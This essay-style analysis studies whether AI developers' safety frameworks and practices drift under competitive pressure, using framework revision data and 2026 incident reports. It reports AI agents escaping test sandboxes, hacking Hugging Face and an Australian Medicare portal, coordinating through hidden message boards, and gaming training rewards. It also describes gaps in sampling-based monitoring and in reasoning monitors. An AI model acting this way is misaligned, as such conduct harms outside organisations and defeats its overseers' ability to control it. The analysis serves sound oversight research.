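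OpenAI tightened its rules within weeks of news of the attack on Hugging Face. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, the company paused work on its new model Astra on 7 August and followed with wider changes on 18 August. However, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI denied responding solely to the attack. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, also spoke of preparing for similar developments outside the company, which suggests that rivals may have been a factor too.

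The coding rules strongly affect the doubtful entries. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, reports appeared in the weeks before OpenAI's 2025 revision that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led its preparedness work, replied that automation had allowed "a good balance". Shorter reviews suggest pressure to release models quickly, but they are neither a rival's move nor a finding about danger. A coder with a narrow definition of a competitive event would leave the cell blank. Google DeepMind's case is hard to code because, as Stelling and colleagues noted, the company explained too little.

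The date of a change can also be disputed. Most commentators place the end of Anthropic's pause commitment in February 2026, but Zhu found that it had already weakened in October 2024. For models that needed ASL-3 protection, Anthropic that month replaced its promise to pause if safeguards fell behind with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". It did not list this change in its changelog. Anthropic could answer that the interim measures had to give the same level of assurance, and that it still promised not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards. But anyone who accepts Zhu's reading has to look for the cause 16 months earlier.

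### Why dates alone prove little

If an important rival model came out every 49 days, a date picked at random would fall within 14 days of a release 57 per cent of the time, because the 14 days before and after each release make up 28 of every 49 days. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. At that rate of releases, an average of four or five of those revisions (8 × 28/49 = 4.6) would fall within 14 days of a release even if the company paid no attention to its rivals.

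Seven matches out of eight would not meet the usual standard, which requires a less than 5 per cent probability of doing at least as well by chance. Chance would produce seven or more matches about 8 per cent of the time, so only a full eight would be enough.

Counting only releases that came before the revision helps, because it lowers the chance of a match to 29 per cent (14/49), and five matches out of eight would then just meet the standard. But this rule misses slow responses, since a company that spends months on a rewrite may publish it long after the event that prompted it. It also misses early ones, since a company may hear of a rival's plans and publish its revision before the release.

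Anthropic's eight revisions are also not separate pieces of evidence. Five of them took effect in the 134 days from 24 February to 8 July 2026, and versions 3.1 to 3.4 largely adjusted what version 3.0 had introduced. If those five count as one decision, four cases remain, and all four would have to follow a release within a fortnight to meet the standard.

Pooling several companies would give the test more statistical power. Zhu lists 19 pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers. With the same 29 per cent chance of a match, ten of the 19 revisions would have to follow a release within 14 days for the result to be significant. That many is achievable, so the test is worth running, although the developers' revisions are not fully independent either, because each company reads what the others publish.

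### Events and reasons that fit two categories

Safety news is also frequent. If it too came every 49 days, independently of the releases, about a third of randomly dated revisions (0.57 × 0.57) would fall within a fortnight of both a release and safety news, and only 18 per cent would fall near neither. A coder could find support for either theory in the revisions that fall near both.

Sometimes a single event is both safety evidence and competitive news. Astra's skill at hacking was a warning to OpenAI's safety staff and also a sign that the company had a very capable product. A rival's release is competitive news, but under OpenAI's competitor clause it is also information about the overall level of risk, so a change under that clause would look like both learning and competition. One workable rule is to classify each revision by what the company says it learned, either that a danger was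 larger or smaller than it had thought or that a rule had put it at a disadvantage.

Dates alone could wrongly suggest that version 3.0 was a response to an ultimatum from the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that on the same day, 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use of Claude. But the dispute concerned Anthropic's usage policies on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the company cannot have rewritten its whole scaling policy in response to an ultimatum from that day. Exactly 14 days earlier, Anthropic had also reported difficulty in ruling out the AI research threshold, which would count as safety information and falls just inside the window.

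The reasons for a revision are more informative than its date, but companies choose which reasons to publish. Zhu counts only what a company publishes and excludes employees' personal posts. Under that rule, version 3.0 counts as a response to competition. If Karnofsky's post about design flaws is included, version 3.0 looks somewhat more like a result of learning. Readers can also look beyond the official reason. The Wall Street Journal blamed competitive pressure, and Mowshowitz thought its account left a lot out but was not wrong.

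Companies sometimes give reasons for revisions that involve neither safety evidence nor competitors. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, explaining in its changelog that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". The European Union's code of practice requires an assessment at least every twelve months. A developer that had promised more than the law requires may use the law as a reason to promise less, regardless of its rivals' actions or its test results.

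Barkett and colleagues suggest checking official reasons against the testimony of people who have left AI companies. They name Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, whose accounts all concern OpenAI and date from May to September 2024, before any of the revisions in the table. These accounts may show what conditions at OpenAI were like before its 2025 rewrite, but they cannot show why the company made it. Researchers would need drafts, minutes or witnesses to establish that.

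### The direction of 710 commitments

Zhu's study is the closest to the proposed one. It records the direction of each change and whether it was disclosed, but not the reasons for it or the events that preceded it. Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of earlier and later versions. Zhu split each earlier version into individual commitments, then recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed each one in the later version, or moved it to another document. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, threshold or strength, so replacing "will" with "may" counted but simple rewording did not. Including newly added commitments, this gave 710 entries.

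Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. Weakening made up the majority of changes in nine of the twelve pairs. This matches the steady loosening that Barkett and colleagues expect under normalization, but a series of deliberate retreats would produce the same figure.

The 75 per cent figure also depends on two choices about what to count. Zhu's rules class a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one way and looser in another, and without those 54 cases the share is 70 per cent. The figure also leaves out 173 new commitments. If all of them counted as strengthening, weakening would make up 48 per cent of material changes (230 of 479). Counting them all that way would be too generous, since a new promise to publish a report does not make up for a lost promise to pause. Still, saying that three quarters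 of changes weaken the frameworks overstates what the study found.

Some companies moved in both directions. Google DeepMind loosened more commitments than it tightened in version 3.0, then tightened ten and loosened six in version 3.1, seven months later. Meta's April 2026 version strengthened 13 commitments, weakened 11 and added 57. In one of the more important weakenings, Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for models at the "high" risk level. This gives some support to the AI Safety Index's complaint about Meta, although that complaint was about pausing development, not release. The totals are a poor measure of how much protection a revision removed, because they count this change the same as an edit to a reporting schedule.

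Companies did disclose weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. Their own accounts failed to identify the change, or named only the general subject, for 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 clearly identified eight of the ten strengthenings and none of the six weakenings. Zhu argues that Vaughan's structural secrecy cannot explain this, because people who lose track of details should overlook strengthenings and weakenings equally. The pattern fits better with older work by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who described organisations that present themselves differently from how they operate. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, since the people who write changelogs may simply be keener on the new measures.

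The difference nearly disappears if a vague mention counts as disclosure. By that standard, companies left out 33 per cent of weakenings and 30 per cent of strengthenings. They were more likely to mention a subject without saying how the rule had changed when they had loosened it than when they had tightened it.

Claude models did the first round of coding and all the repeat checks. The author, who also wrote the rules, settled the disagreements, and no other person coded independently. On whether a company had announced a change, two further Claude models reached an alpha of about 0.6 against the final codes, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff sets as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. They agreed far more on the direction of changes. Anthropic makes Claude and is one of the companies in the study, which is awkward, but the models do not seem to have favoured it. Weakenings made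 up 88 per cent of the changes in Anthropic's two traced revisions and 67 per cent of the other companies' changes.

A study of framework texts also misses stricter measures that companies announce elsewhere, such as OpenAI's restrictions in August 2026 and Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait that November. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident or credible concern about one had caused the delay. The delay came in the same month as METR's finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, which is safety information, and the company's stock market debut, which added investor pressure. Reuters noted that the wait was much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei had recommended, and interpreted the gap as a sign of investor pressure.

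A coder could therefore record this step as either a tightening or a compromise with competition. A coder who read only the frameworks would miss it and date OpenAI's tightening to whenever the new text appears. Companies have often written relaxations into their frameworks on the day the changes took effect, so a study that leaves out announcements like this one will make the record look more one-sided than it is.

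## Whether practice has slipped without being noticed

Comparing framework texts, as Zhu did, cannot show whether staff still work the way the texts describe. People can leave a safeguard switched off, or trust one that has stopped working, without any change to the policy or its changelog. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both discovered that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems, in some cases months earlier. Both companies published accounts of what their staff had believed and what had really happened.

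### An internet connection that nobody knew was open

Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability with exercises in which they must break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside testing company, provided some of these exercises. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions told each model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Staff at both companies believed this too, but a misunderstanding between them had left the connection open, and three Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. In the worst case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

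The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic had found all three by 24 July, so the false belief lasted about three months. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The two affected organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed anything. OpenAI has reported that its own models also reached the internet through a misconfigured Irregular test.

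A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explained why the company had not caught the problem sooner. Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it ran automated checks on a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

Random sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. The incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic eventually reviewed. If staff had checked a random 1 per cent of those runs, they would have had a 94 per cent chance of missing all six (0.99⁶). For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, they would have needed to check about 40 per cent. Rasmussen worried that a defence could decay unnoticed while other defences remained in place. Here the first defence had almost no backup, and its failure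 did not stop the tests from running.

### What OpenAI staff saw before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI runs a similar test of hacking ability, called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended the agents taking the test to have no contact with one another or the internet. By mid-May, agents in OpenAI's training runs had found a way to leave messages for one another, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. OpenAI published a technical report in August that includes what its staff saw at each stage.

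| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board's significance |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
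| 5 to 7 July | Signs that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and restarted the evaluations |
| 17 July | A public notice from Hugging Face, a day earlier, about a break-in | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's own data |
| 19 to 20 July | An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI | Stopped the evaluations, connected them to the break-in and told Hugging Face |

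The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had started it, 55 days after the first sightings. Hugging Face had detected the attack on its own. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, citing unnamed people familiar with the investigation, reports that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew of it.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

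OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimated in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI published that post and the technical report on the same day, but judged its staff differently in the two. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the post that they "should have". Only the second wording is an admission that staff had enough information and ought to have acted. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) took the stronger reading, reporting that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed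 to act on them.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent read non-public program files and settings, though OpenAI said it found no sign of access to patients' records.

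Neither OpenAI nor the agency knew about the breach when it happened. OpenAI's security team recorded it by 12 August, 54 days later, while reviewing past agent activity after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the agency, in an email to an address for public tip-offs, which staff read the next afternoon. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling the agency. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email.

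The portal was one of many targets. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI is reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025, so the total may grow.

### Single errors or drift

Drift requires a repeated departure that people come to accept. People can't accept what they haven't seen, so the open connection in Anthropic's tests and the Medicare breach are poor examples of normalization. In both cases the safety margin was smaller than people believed, but neither shows that anyone had gradually persuaded themselves to accept a smaller one.

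They may still be drift in the political scientists' sense, where a rule stays the same while circumstances change its effect. Anthropic began testing its models' hacking skills in February 2025, with 40 exercises. An unverified test environment may have been a tolerable risk when a model could do little with an internet connection. By 2026 the models could do much more, so the same arrangement had become dangerous even though no one had loosened it. Anthropic acknowledged that an exercise with only fictional targets can look low-risk, and wrote that it needs to change how it thinks about such threats as models improve.

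OpenAI described a route similar to Rasmussen's in its technical report. It warned that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks, or from people who lack the context to see that a change affects security. It concluded that companies should keep testing whether their defences still hold rather than check a system only once.

The Hugging Face attack comes closest to what Vaughan found at NASA. Staff saw agents overstepping their limits in late May, late June and early July, and the evaluations carried on or soon restarted. The responders' decision on 27 June to let the run continue matters most, because they had already traced the alert to agents using a message board. This was normalization if they continued because earlier activity of this kind had done no harm, but a fairly understandable misjudgement if they expected a hacking test to produce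 odd network traffic. OpenAI has not published their reasoning.

It explains the late May sightings as a failure of communication, since leaders handling the July incident did not know what an internal team had seen. This explanation fits what Vaughan called structural secrecy and does not require anyone to have accepted the danger.

Outside investigators have not settled the question. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and read over a thousand transcripts, largely with the help of AI agents. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine, starting on 26 June, and the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation were outside their scope. They disclosed that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.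 They studied why the agents behaved as they did, and nobody independent has published a comparable study of the reasons for the staff's behaviour.

A separate episode shows more clearly how OpenAI classified such behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used a nearly abandoned German programming wiki as a private message board for about two months, making more than 15,000 edits. Outside researchers made this public in September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed the incident. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the incident "an instance of misalignment similar to the ones we'd shared".

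This is the clearest hint of normalization in OpenAI's own words. At NASA, reviewers compared new O-ring damage with earlier damage and found it familiar. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies systematically investigate every anomaly in a model's behaviour rather than absorb it into a known category of risk. OpenAI can reply that it had published the earlier examples, which a company hiding a problem would not do. It also said that its disclosure practices needed to expand. Still, the familiar label seems to have made a large incident look less urgent.

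OpenAI's narrow reading of its misalignment rule in February supports the same conclusion. That reading exempted models that could not work autonomously for long periods, but by July OpenAI's agents were sustaining an attack over several days. The attack doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the rule, because the agents were in an evaluation, which may not count as the large-scale internal use that the rule covers. But it suggests that the ability to work autonomously for long periods, which OpenAI had said it could not robustly test, was closer than the narrow reading allowed for.

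The best evidence of a gradual slide at Anthropic comes from training. The company uses large numbers of practice tasks to train its models, and some have flaws that reward cheating. By the spring of 2026 it was producing tasks faster than it could vet them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false positives, so faulty tasks stayed in use longer.

Anthropic also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning. It tries hard to avoid this because such training could teach a model to hide its real thinking. It did not say what share of runs were affected or how long this had gone on.

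Production pressure and dismissed warnings are both part of Vaughan's account, but a reviewer who wrongly dismisses one warning has not necessarily lowered a standard. To show drift, Anthropic would have to find that reviewers had become more willing to dismiss similar warnings over time. Anthropic found this problem itself, as it had found its late evaluations in 2024, and this time it changed its practice by tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings.

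### Former staff and Johann Rehberger on getting used to risk

Three former OpenAI employees described the company's practices before any of this happened. Jan Leike, who helped lead its research on controlling highly capable AI, wrote when he left in May 2024 that safety culture and processes had come second to products. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, said he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. William Saunders told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that, for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models.

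Saunders' account is the most useful here because it describes a weakness that lasted for long periods, which is at least a repeated departure. It does not establish whether managers knew of the weakness and had accepted it. Leike's complaint is about priorities, and a company can knowingly put products first while still recognizing the danger. All three had left OpenAI well before 2026, so none of them can explain why the evaluation continued on 27 June.

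The security researcher Johann Rehberger makes a broader argument about the companies that sell AI agents and the organisations that use them. Willison (2025) quotes and endorses it in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger starts from the fact that a language model's output is probabilistic, so the same instructions don't always produce the same behaviour. An attacker can also plant instructions in a document that the model reads, a technique called prompt injection. Nobody can therefore rely on a model to follow its instructions.

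Companies nevertheless let these models take actions with real consequences. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, and people gradually become less careful or stop checking because "it worked last time". Rehberger thinks they are mistaking the lack of a successful attack for good security. Dekker made the same point about uneventful flights.

Unlike the normalization view of safety frameworks, this argument does not require anyone to revise a rule. A company could keep a requirement for human approval in its policy while its staff approve everything without reading it. But Rehberger, as Willison quotes him, describes a mechanism without measuring how often people skip their checks or whether they skip them more than before. He is also mainly describing products in use, where customers run agents with safeguards that the companies had left off in their tests.

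The 2026 incidents support part of his case. Anthropic told its models something about their environment that nobody had verified, and it now asks outside testers to check the configuration before every evaluation. The incidents also suggest that people had many chances to get used to misbehaving agents. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies.

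### Pauses and a shelved release

If people at these companies had become used to the danger, they would have had little reason to stop profitable work when something went wrong. In 2026 they stopped several times. The table shows whether a published rule required each stop.

| Step | What prompted it | Did a written rule require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, February | Signs that the model was gaming its rewards | None cited |
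| Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, April | Faulty tasks were outpacing its checks | None cited |
| Anthropic stopped cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training for several weeks, July and August | The three break-ins | None cited |
| OpenAI stopped all work with the research model behind most of the attack, 25 July | The attack on Hugging Face | None cited |
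| OpenAI paused one kind of training on models meant for release, August | The attack, and the abilities of its coming model, Astra | Not clearly |
| OpenAI paused training and other work involving tools for its most capable models, September | An agent in training had got round limits on internet access | Possibly |
| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Possibly |

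The two September entries are based on press reports. The Press Trust of India described the pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), and Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the shelved release in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Anthropic's policy could not have required its pauses in July and August, because its remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic presented its steps as decisions to put safety before speed within the company.

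OpenAI's position is less clear. It confirmed only on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, so its rule to halt development at that level had not clearly taken effect before the August pause. The rule may have applied to the September pause, although an agent's behaviour, rather than a new finding about the model's abilities, prompted it. OpenAI's framework also requires adequate safeguards before a model with dangerous abilities goes on sale, which could have covered the shelved release. But OpenAI judges whether its safeguards are adequate, so the framework would also have allowed the release.

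The pauses required real sacrifices. OpenAI wrote that the work had caused significant delays to its research, and Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring. These are good reasons to doubt that either company's leaders had stopped taking the danger seriously. But without a clear rule for when a company must pause, outsiders cannot hold it to a pause, and they would probably never learn of one that it considered and rejected.

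A pause after a disaster is weak evidence against drift. NASA grounded the shuttle for more than two and a half years after Challenger, and still lost Columbia to a problem it had come to accept. Stopping before anyone outside has been harmed is better evidence, because NASA's managers kept flying at that point. Anthropic's rollback in February, its freeze in April and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra are all examples of this. But OpenAI's staff faced the same choice in June and decided to continue.

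As part of its response, OpenAI is now writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. If such rules had existed in June, the staff on call might not have been the ones deciding whether to continue.

There is some evidence that AI companies now detect and report lapses faster. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports Kwon's testimony that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it should not. When an agent breached a New South Wales government system in the autumn, OpenAI told the state within 48 hours, compared with 83 days for the Medicare portal. Anthropic's new monitor can block a model's attempt to escape a test and can alert a person. Both systems monitor mainly for the kind of failure the companies have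 already had.
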